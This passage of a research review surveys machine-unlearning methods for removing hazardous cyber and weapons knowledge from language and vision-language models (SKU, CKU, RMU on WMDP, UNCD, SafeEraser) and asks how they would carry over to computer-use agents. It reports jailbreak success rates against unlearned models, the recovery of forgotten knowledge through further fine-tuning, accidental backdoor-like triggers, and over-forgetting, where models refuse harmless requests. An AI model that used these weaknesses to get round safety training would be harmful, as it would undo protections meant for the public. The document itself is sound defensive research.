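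GPT-4 was instructed to count blank output, irrelevant remarks and random text as harmless if they contained no sensitive words, and refusals also counted as harmless. The 3% harmful-answer rate therefore doesn't show whether the harmful knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

Liu and colleagues also removed the modules one at a time. Without the mismatched answers, the harmful rate on the forget set rose from 3% to 25.5% for OPT-2.7B, 28.5% for Llama-2-7B and 34.5% for Llama-2-13B. Without the preservation module, the harmful rate stayed between 3% and 8.5%, but perplexity on ordinary questions rose by one to six points. Most of SKU's gain over the plain task vector therefore came from training the copy to give harmful answers to the wrong questions.

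Training the copy to answer a question about lawns with an answer about robbing a bank teaches it to respond to harmful questions with harmful-sounding text, but nothing about lawns. Subtracting what it learned may therefore mostly remove a general tendency to answer this way, and the facts could survive. SKU may also outperform the plain task vector simply because its extra training produced a larger weight change, in which case the plain task vector might have matched it with a scaling factor above 1. Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison. In their results for Llama-2-7B, longer training of the copy cut SKU's harmful rate from 44% to 3% while perplexity rose only from 23.92 to 24.86, so the size of the change clearly matters.

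### No test on an agent

Every test consisted of one direct question and one answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try jailbreaks. They also did not fine-tune the unlearned models to see whether the harmful answers returned, which is a concern because SKU's own first stage is a short procedure for making a model more harmful.

They also did not give the models tools or multi-step tasks. Their measures of ordinary performance would miss the kind of damage that matters most in an agent. If subtraction shifted an agent's clicks by 50 pixels, the agent would press the wrong button, even though its output would be just as fluent and almost identical in wording.

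Nobody seems to have filled this gap since. In their 2026 survey of threats to computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues sort defences into 14 families, including input validation, adversarial training and output monitoring, but not unlearning. The closest family to unlearning is data sanitisation, which removes malicious examples from the training data before a model learns from them. SKU doesn't appear in the survey's text or references. Chen and colleagues based the survey on 124 papers and say that they may have missed recent work, so a test of SKU on an agent could still exist. But the omission suggests that people who defend agents have not taken up the method.

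The subtraction step itself has stayed in use longer. ToolDelete, a method for making a model forget how to use a tool, includes a form of it, and *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) addresses knowledge negation when requests to forget keep arriving.

### Constrained Knowledge Unlearning

SKU tries to be selective by controlling what the harmful copy learns. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CKU, a method that instead limits which weights can change, without a harmful copy or subtraction. CKU freezes the weights that seem to matter most for useful knowledge and applies gradient ascent to others.

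The method works on a model's MLP layers, the parts of each processing block that researchers believe hold much of its factual knowledge. The paper speaks of scoring neurons, but the formula gives a score to each individual weight $w$:

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|\,\right]$$

The average is taken over ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The product estimates how much the loss on an answer would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient scores 0.002, so the first is a higher priority for protection. Li and colleagues froze the top-scoring 80% of weights in each layer. They then used gradient ascent on harmful answers to the 520 questions in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and stopped once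 those answers had become unlikely enough. This cutoff keeps the forget term from growing without limit, but it acts more abruptly than NPO, which weakens the updates gradually.

Unlike SKU, CKU started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The tests used jailbreaks. The table below shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. RSFT is a rival defence that fine-tunes a model to resist attack prompts. The first three rows use harmful questions that resemble those in the forget set but are not in it.

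| Attack | Original | RSFT | CKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed role-play prompt (AIM) | 10.79% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Ready-made strings of odd text (simplified GCG) | 4.08% | 0.96% | 1.68% |
| Prompts evolved by a search program (AutoDAN) | 27.10% | 16.07% | 12.71% |
| Changed sampling settings, with the developer's standing instructions | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| Changed sampling settings, without those instructions | 92% | 81% | 71% |

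CKU did best or tied for best on four of the five. It barely reduced general ability, with average accuracy on five commonsense and reasoning benchmarks falling from 57.54% to 57.51%, and from 61.24% to 61.18% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of these benchmarks covers computer use or subjects close to the forgotten material.

The scoring, which is meant to make the method selective, contributed less than the paper's discussion implies. When Li and colleagues froze weights at random, the GCG attack succeeded 2.16% of the time, compared with 1.20% when they chose them by score. Average accuracy was 57.42% compared with 57.85%, a difference of less than half a percentage point, which they call a considerable loss of ability. Much of the good result may come from light training that leaves most weights untouched, whichever weights those are.

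Freezing important weights also protects any harmful knowledge stored in them. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why attacks still sometimes worked. This would be a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and administrators rely on many of the same facts. For an agent, the scoring data would at least have to include trajectories as well as written instructions, or the method would have no basis for protecting the weights that guide clicking.

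The last row of the table suggests that the harmful knowledge was not removed. An attacker who left out the standing instructions and varied how the model picks its words still succeeded 71% of the time, without a specially crafted prompt. That figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. SKU's judge would have counted the same useless answer as harmless, so the two papers' rates can't be compared. Li and colleagues did not check whether further training brought the harmful answers back, and they did not test CKU on an agent either.

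## Disrupting a model's processing of hazardous text: RMU and the WMDP benchmark

The evaluations of SKU and CKU tested whether a model still gave harmful answers, but did not separately measure how much hazardous knowledge it held. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for measuring that knowledge and a new unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The models in its experiments are long out of date, but researchers still rely on both the benchmark and RMU. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, November 2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) takes its forget set from WMDP and treats RMU as the method to outperform. The evidence comes from language models answering written questions, mostly multiple-choice, not from agents.

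### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The WMDP questions are proxies because a public list of questions and answers about building a weapon would help someone build one. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. For example, a cyberweapon needs a trigger, a payload and a way to infect a machine, and the questions cover components that are mainly useful for attack. Li and colleagues assumed that a model that had lost this surrounding knowledge would also have lost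 the dangerous knowledge. They could check this in biology because they had withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, had about the same accuracy on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues report no such check for cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack very unevenly. About 1,240 concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, which includes reading program code and taking apart network packets. Only 20 concern reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because finding and exploiting a weakness is often the hardest stage, and one where a language model might help a lot. Breaking into a network takes much more than picking the right option out of four, so a high score doesn't show that a model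 could carry out an attack, though a low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge an attacker would need.

Some of the questions are also easy to guess. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions when they saw only the answer options. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a cybersecurity question that asks what a testing tool's "max_len" setting does (it sets the maximum length of a test input). A model with none of the relevant knowledge could therefore still score somewhat above 25%.

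### How RMU works

RMU targets a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, while gradient ascent and NPO target its outputs. At each layer, every token has its own list of these numbers, which encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at an early layer whenever it processes hazardous text, so that the later layers receive little usable information.

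1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and picks an early layer, $\ell$. Li and colleagues used layer 7 in two of their models and layer 15 in the third.
2. The developer draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, as long as a token's list of activations, with entries between 0 and 1, and rescales it to length 1. It stays the same throughout training.
3. The model reads a batch of forget text. The forget loss measures how far its activations at layer $\ell$ are from the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$.
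4. The model and its frozen copy both read a batch of retain text. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are.
5. Training adjusts the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to reduce both losses. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat for a few hundred batches.

The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right]$$

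Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the model being trained, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and the double bars with the square stand for squared distance. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The retain loss has the same form, with the frozen copy's activations $M_0(t)$ as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

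Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly changes to the model's original activations are penalised. The settings were $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$ for Zephyr-7B, and $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for the larger Yi-34B. Unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, the forget loss has a minimum, which is zero when every activation matches the target.

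An earlier version of RMU steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whatever the direction. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when applied to middle and later layers.

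Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with an invented family in which the father is a florist and the mother a game developer. If RMU moves every token of the forget text to the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents and have to answer the same way about each. They also show that the forget loss splits into two parts. For $m$ tokens with activations $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and average $\bar z$, and leaving aside a constant factor,

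$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \|\bar z - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j - \bar z\|^2$$

The first part measures how far the average is from the target, and the second measures how spread out the tokens are. Suppose two tokens have activations $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ and the target is $(6, 8)$. The loss is 54, of which 52 comes from the average and 2 from the spread. If the model adds $(4, 6)$ to both, they become $(5, 9)$ and $(7, 7)$, and the loss falls from 54 to 2. But the two tokens are as far apart as before, so the information that distinguishes them is still there. A shift like this can still disrupt the later layers, which were not trained on activations of that size. So a low forget loss doesn't show whether RMU has destroyed the information or only moved it somewhere the rest of the model can't use it.

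### What RMU removed and what it damaged

Li and colleagues used research papers for the biology forget set and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for the cybersecurity forget set. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including computer security. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%.

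| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security | MMLU, college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 84.0 | 63.0 |
| after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 67.0 |

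RMU lowered accuracy on both hazardous subjects to close to random guessing, and lowered general knowledge scores by one or two points. Conversation scores fell by at most 0.23 on a ten-point scale. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that removed the most cybersecurity knowledge still left accuracy on that subject at 35.0%, and it cut the MMLU score to 40.7%.

The worrying results for agents are in the computer-security column. Yi-34B lost 38 points there, almost two thirds of its margin over guessing, on questions from an ordinary academic exam. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this loss because computer security is one of 57 subjects. Even a fall from 84% to zero would lower the average by no more than about 1.5 points.

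Much of the damage probably comes from the retain set, because Wikipedia articles on general subjects do little to show which computing knowledge the model should keep. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of text about operating systems, databases and web development, but RMU worked better without it because this text was similar enough to the forget text to partly reteach what the model was supposed to forget. They suggest that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to make the method more precise by altering only the parts of the activations that matter most for the forget text.

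RMU can also disturb work that has nothing to do with security. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on a harmless question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training, except that here the developer plants it by accident. As a remedy, they add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during training. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads whole screens of text that it didn't choose. An error log or a colleague's email could easily contain such a word, although they didn't test this.

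There is only weak evidence that RMU removes knowledge durably. An automated search for jailbreak text got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. A model that had never learned the subject would more likely give a fluent wrong answer, so the gibberish suggests that RMU disrupted the model's processing rather than cleanly removing the knowledge. Further training on the cybersecurity forget text restored the model's score, so Li and colleagues presented RMU as protection for models that stay on a company's servers. In a July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that no family of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

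### UNCD: which attack skills survive

A fall in cybersecurity accuracy from 50% to 29% could mean that a model lost a little of every skill, or that it lost some skills completely and kept others. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD to tell these cases apart. UNCD is based on cognitive diagnosis, which educational researchers use to work out which topics a student has mastered from their correct answers.

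The questions follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. These purposes include reconnaissance, privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than one's account allows) and collection (gathering data from a machine the attacker has already entered). GPT-4o wrote about 34,000 questions across 14 of these groups, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. About 26,000 questions test one technique each, while the other 8,000 describe a scenario and involve about two techniques on average. A further 2,000 test ordinary computer science, such as networks and operating systems.

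Because a scenario question draws on several skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. The diagnosis therefore fits a statistical model to all the answers at once:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta - \beta)\odot q\big)\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ lists the model's mastery of each group of skills, and $\beta$ lists how much mastery the question requires. The list $q$ has a 1 for each group that the question involves and a 0 for the rest, so only those groups count. The function $f$ rises with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns its result into a probability. Fitting this formula to thousands of answers gives a score for each group.

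Lang and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on two small open-weight models. Their forget set consisted of reports about real cyberattacks that GPT-4o had rated highly relevant to offensive operations. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Attack questions | Ordinary computer science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.96% | 57.19% | 62.19% |
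| Gradient ascent | 13.86% | 16.00% | 28.56% |
| Gradient difference | 16.81% | 30.17% | 59.84% |
| NPO with a retain term | 50.10% | 55.27% | 59.96% |
| RMU | 58.68% | 56.55% | 61.13% |

Gradient difference appears to work on attack questions, but the model kept some skill at collection and lost nearly half of its ordinary computer science knowledge, which an agent needs. NPO with a retain term left reconnaissance skills almost intact. Gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with KL minimization, produced similar scores of 56.27% and 57.39%. The first model had mostly lost one group of skills, acquiring tools and infrastructure for an attack, while the second had lost a little across several groups.

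Privilege escalation was one of the skills that remained. Lang and colleagues ran a second round of unlearning on it in four of the treated Llama models, including the RMU one, using extra forget text generated by a language model. This lowered the models' mastery of privilege escalation but slightly weakened other abilities. A developer could repeat the process for other remaining skills, but the small losses in other abilities would add up.

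We can't conclude much about RMU from its weak result here, because Lang and colleagues reused the settings for Zephyr-7B, although Li and colleagues had needed a value of $c$ almost 50 times larger for their other two models. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for suitable settings and lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 24%. The untuned result is still a warning against copying published settings to a new model. On Mistral-7B, RMU lowered scores by about ten points on attack questions and about nine on MMLU, so it was hardly selective.

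The diagnosis also has limits. Average mastery and plain accuracy have a correlation of 0.93, so a developer learns almost nothing new from the average, and the useful part is the breakdown by skill. A model that can't answer questions about privilege escalation might still achieve it as an agent, by trying commands and reading the error messages.

### Who chooses the forget set

All of these results depend on the contents of the forget set. For biology, Li and colleagues trained on the same papers that the experts had used to write the test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub with about twenty terms, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much practical help it would give an attacker, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The search terms included "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis", which are also routine work for network administrators and software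 testers. The researchers built no forget set for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

A forget set can fail by leaving out facts the model knows or by including facts it never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both failures with gradient ascent on TOFU's invented authors. The researchers trained a model to forget some of the facts it knew about 20 authors, and its average probability for those answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For other facts about the same authors, the probability fell only to 0.624, about as far as for authors who were not targeted at all (0.658), so the omitted facts suffered general damage but no specific forgetting. When the researchers added facts that the model had never learned to the forget set, the probability for the untargeted authors dropped to 0.412. Training a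 model to forget facts it doesn't know does harm because the training has nothing specific to act on. The numbers won't carry over from personal facts to hacking skills, but a developer who doesn't know exactly what a model has learned about cyberattacks could make both mistakes at once.

Expert curation is slow and expensive, and Zhu and colleagues tried to do without it. Their method needs only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, divides the subject into 10 areas and lists 20 points in each area for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters become the forget set.

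They compared this with WMDP's forget set and three cheaper ones: facts GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword, passages it picked from large public text collections, and an earlier team's set from CTFTime, a site about hacking competitions. The table shows RMU's results on the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work out in writing.

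| Forget set | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU, computer security | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5% | 59.6% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| WMDP's own | 24.4% | 59.7% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Generated textbook | 24.4% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 48.7% |
| Keyword facts | 23.0% | 59.8% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| Filtered passages | 26.6% | 59.6% | 64.7% | 29.0% |
| CTFTime | 27.0% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 4.5% |

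Here the generated textbook did as well as WMDP's set, and the simple keyword facts did slightly better than both. Zhu and colleagues describe the textbook sets as comparable to the experts' overall, which slightly overstates the results. Across both subjects, two models and three unlearning methods, WMDP's set had the better combined score for forgetting and general ability in 9 of 12 comparisons. Its lead was clear in biology but mostly tiny in cybersecurity, where the set also failed badly once. In biology, the multi-stage writing process made the text more varied and improved unlearning, but in cybersecurity simpler versions worked just as well.

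The last column of the table matters most for computer use. Unlearning with CTFTime's text almost eliminated the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, yet its MMLU score was the same as with WMDP's set. Choosing a multiple-choice answer takes a single token, but a written solution, like an agent's task, takes many steps. A developer who checked an unlearned agent only with multiple-choice exams could therefore miss damage of this size. The small loss in computer security is not typical. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 25.0% in that subject after RMU with WMDP's set and 29.3% with the textbook, both close to guessing.

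Deciding what a model should forget still takes judgement when the process is automated. Experts deliberately focused WMDP on offensive knowledge, but the textbook generator receives only the word "cybersecurity". A cybersecurity chapter for elementary-school pupils is likely to cover strong passwords and suspicious emails, which an agent may need to know about to recognise the phishing pages and malicious attachments in OS-BLIND.

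## Unlearning in models that read screenshots

The forget sets in the RMU and UNCD experiments contained only text, but most computer-use agents receive the screen as an image. Their base models are vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's typed request.

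A harmful request can reach the model in several ways. A user can type it, put the same words into a picture, or split it between the two, for example by typing a question about how to make "the object in this picture" and attaching a picture of a weapon. Unlearning that works for one of these may fail for another. Most of the evidence comes from chat models answering single questions about images, and some of it concerns harmless facts.

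### Does forgetting carry over from text to images?

Early results were encouraging. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that because the language model processes every input, unlearning there with text alone might also protect against attacks that use images. They combined gradient ascent on harmful answers with training on refusals and a KL term to preserve ordinary answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight vision-language model, this cut the success rate of one set of image-and-text attacks from 75.7% to 7.5%, and of another from 37.5% to 1.8%.

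Unlearning with image-and-text examples left attack success rates of 28.5% and 21.0%, higher than with text examples alone, and the researchers concluded that the image-and-text examples offered no benefit. But the two forget sets differed in content as well as format. The image examples all came from FigStep, a collection of harmful requests shown as images of text. When the researchers trained refusals on a more varied image collection, the first attack's success rate was 7.9%, compared with 61.1% when they used FigStep. The text examples may have worked better because they were more varied.

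Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, applied the same loss to three vision-language models and tested whether unlearning transferred from images to text and from text to images. After unlearning with images, typed requests for related harmful content still succeeded 13.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 9.7% on IDEFICS and 2.8% on InstructBLIP. Part of the variation is probably due to how the models connect images to language. InstructBLIP, for example, compresses every image into 32 tokens.

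Unlearning with text seemed to carry over better, since FigStep's pictures succeeded less than 0.5% of the time after it. But Balaji and colleagues made 90 new pictures of harmful text in 11 styles, including role-play and foreign languages. These succeeded 16.3% to 39.4% of the time. An agent sees text in far more fonts and layouts than either collection contains.

The true rates for the new pictures are uncertain. The 16.3% to 39.4% range comes from LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, which missed 74% of the unsafe answers that human reviewers found after unlearning. Balaji and colleagues also report that the attacks recovered 58% to 69% of the forgotten behaviour, but they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, even gibberish.

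A model can also lose the link between a picture and a fact while keeping the fact. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* with 139 harmless concepts, such as landmarks, car brands and fruits. They asked about each concept by name and by photograph, using photographs the model had not seen during unlearning. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts fell from 88.8% to 2.5% with photographs, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% with names. A test that used only photographs would have suggested near-complete forgetting.

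Gradient difference reduced both scores, to 13.9% and 31.1%. It also lowered accuracy on photographs of concepts the model was supposed to keep, from 86.7% to 56.7%. None of the nine methods thoroughly removed the chosen concepts while leaving the others intact.

### SafeEraser: 28,800 questions about pictures

SafeEraser, a benchmark by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEERASER*, moves from harmless facts to harmful requests. It has 3,000 images, of which 2,400 are harmful and 600 are normal. The harmful ones cover illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sex and privacy. The 28,800 question-answer pairs form three equal sets:

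- The forget set pairs harmful images with questions such as how to carry out the activity shown. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the harmful answers, so the set contains things that the model could already say.
- The retain set asks harmless questions about the same images and the subjects they show.
- The "prompt decouple" set pairs the forget set's questions with harmless images, and the original model's answers serve as the correct ones.

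The benchmark measures forgetting by the share of answers that contain harmful content (the attack success rate) and the share that are refusals. It reports both rates on the training examples (efficacy) and on unseen examples (generality).

Four other measures track what the model keeps after unlearning. On the retain set, ROUGE measures how much wording the model's answers share with the original model's, and GPT-Eval is GPT-4o's rating of answer quality out of 100. Specificity is the average score on seven standard tests of image understanding. The safe answer refusal rate (SARR) is the share of harmless images for which the model refuses to answer a question from the forget set.

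Chen and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and preference optimization, which here means training the model to refuse. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with attack success and refusals measured on unseen harmful examples. "PD" marks the remedy the researchers propose.

| Method | Attack success | Refusals | GPT-Eval | Specificity | SARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
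| Original model | 64.5% | 10.4% | – | 64.4 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100% |
| with PD | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.0 | 28.2 | 28.5% |
| Gradient difference | 1.6% | 0.0% | 85.0 | 26.1 | 100% |
| with PD | 0.5% | 0.4% | 82.8 | 50.7 | 28.0% |
| KL minimization | 1.2% | 0.0% | 78.6 | 37.7 | 100% |
| with PD | 2.8% | 0.3% | 78.3 | 58.3 | 28.9% |
| Refusal training | 0.1% | 100% | 85.4 | 63.7 | 100% |
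| with PD | 0.2% | 99.7% | 86.2 | 64.4 | 30.3% |

All four methods almost eliminated harmful answers, including on unseen examples, but results on the retain set overstated how much the model had kept. After unlearning with gradient difference, GPT-4o rated the model's retain-set answers at 85 out of 100, yet the model's specificity fell from 64.4 to 26.1. Developers who tested an agent only on tasks like those in its retain set could also overestimate what it had kept.

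### Over-forgetting and the prompt decouple loss

A SARR of 100% means the unlearned models failed on every harmless image when the question came from the forget set. Chen and colleagues call this over-forgetting. For example, a model that has unlearned how to carry out "the activity in this picture" for pictures of crimes might also refuse when the picture shows someone baking bread. The researchers conclude that the models have learned to react to the question's wording and have not truly forgotten the harmful knowledge.

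Their remedy, prompt decouple loss, is ordinary training on the third set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{decouple}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)\big]$$

Here $I$ is a harmless image, $q$ is a question from the forget set and $y$ is the original model's answer. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, but training would then make the good answers less likely.) A developer adds the new loss to an existing method. With gradient difference, the total is

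$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD}}$$

Each term on the right is an ordinary training loss, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The minus sign means that training performs gradient ascent on the first loss. The forget and decouple sets contain the same questions, so the model can meet both objectives only by using the image.

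SARR fell to about 30% in every case, and specificity rose, most for gradient difference. The paper's abstract reports a 79.5% reduction in SARR, but its results show SARR falling by 66 to 73 percentage points from starting values of about 100%. The results depend heavily on the weights. Gradient difference worked with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other two weights at 0.75. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the others at 0.25, SARR returned to 100% and GPT-Eval dropped from 82.8 to 29.1.

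SARR is an imperfect measure of over-forgetting. After gradient ascent, the model refused none of the harmful questions but was recorded as refusing all of the harmless ones, so SARR apparently counts meaningless output as refusal. Some of the benchmark's sample questions also ask for hurtful remarks about the people in a picture. Refusing those would be right even if the picture were harmless, but training on the original model's answers would discourage such refusals.

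Refusal training with the remedy was the best method overall, but the benchmark scores only the model's answers, so it cannot show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak on gradient difference and KL minimization, but not on refusal training. The remedy lowered the jailbreaks' success rates, which were already below 5% without it.

Over-forgetting could be especially harmful in an agent, because the meaning of many instructions depends on what is on the screen. "Follow the steps in this document" may be routine or dangerous, depending on the document. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an agent for safety without unlearning. Some of their training examples showed the agent avoiding a hazard, such as a fake login page, and then finishing the task. When they replaced these with extra refusals, success on OSWorld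 fell from 49.7% to 43.2%, while the agent avoided harm about as often as before.

### What GUI agents store about each application

To remove one skill from an agent without damaging others, a developer would need to know whether the model stores its skills separately. The best evidence comes from research on continual learning, which aims to teach a model a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. In *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual Learning of GUI Agents Over Application Streams*, Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on eight of OSWorld's applications, one after another, starting with the VLC media player, the Thunderbird email program and the LibreOffice Writer word processor.

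Their method works on neurons in the model's MLP layers. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, and has its own slice of the layer's weights. For every application, the method records the 2% of neurons with the highest average activation and protects them during later training. If a protected neuron is not highly active in the new application, its weights stay fixed. If it is, the method changes the proposed update $g$ to

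$$\tilde{g} = g - UU^{\top}g$$

where the columns of $U$ are the main directions in which earlier training moved that neuron's weights. The formula removes the part of the update that lies along those directions. For example, if earlier training moved a neuron's weights along $(1, 0)$ and the new update is $(3, 4)$, only $(0, 4)$ remains. After all eight applications, the agent completed 42.7% of the tasks, compared with 37.3% after ordinary training in the same order.

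Shang and colleagues tested whether the chosen neurons held different skills by undoing part of the agent's training after it had learned Writer. In neurons that were highly active only for Thunderbird, they removed the weight changes from the Thunderbird stage. They did the same for Writer. In neurons that were highly active for both, they removed the changes from both stages. The table shows the resulting success rates.

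| Updates removed from | Thunderbird tasks | Writer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Thunderbird neurons | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Writer neurons | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| Shared neurons | 46.7% | 52.4% |

Removing updates from one application's neurons mainly hurt that application, and removing them from shared neurons hurt both. The separation between applications is fairly clear, but the evidence about shared neurons is weaker. The percentages imply about 21 Writer tasks, so the drop from 57.1% to 52.4% is one task. Removing updates from the Writer neurons lowered Thunderbird's score by almost as much, and the researchers treat that as a minor effect. The table also lacks a comparison with removing updates from randomly chosen neurons, which would have been useful because freezing random weights worked nearly as well as careful selection in the CKU experiments.

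The study did not involve unlearning, so what it implies about unlearning is an inference. The results suggest that an agent's weights may store some skills separately enough for a developer to remove one and largely spare another. They also suggest a limit, because editing any neurons used for both attacks and ordinary system administration would damage both skills.

Hazardous knowledge would probably be harder to isolate than these skills. Shang and colleagues had just made the weight changes they wanted to undo, so they had a record of each one. Nobody has such a record for hazardous knowledge, most of which a model acquires during pretraining.

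Chew and colleagues found a similar difference in their own models. Facts added by fine-tuning disappeared quickly during unlearning, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. They also prove, under assumptions they admit are strong, that a model cannot forget the older knowledge without losing some of what it should keep. For fine-tuned facts, a developer can avoid that loss by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning.

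### The missing test on a screenshot-driven agent

No published experiment appears to have unlearned hazardous knowledge from an agent that works from screenshots and then tested the agent on OSWorld, AndroidWorld (a similar test on Android phones) or a comparable benchmark. Kang and colleagues tested this kind of agent on such benchmarks, but they trained it to behave safely rather than to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Shang and colleagues removed only harmless skills from such an agent.

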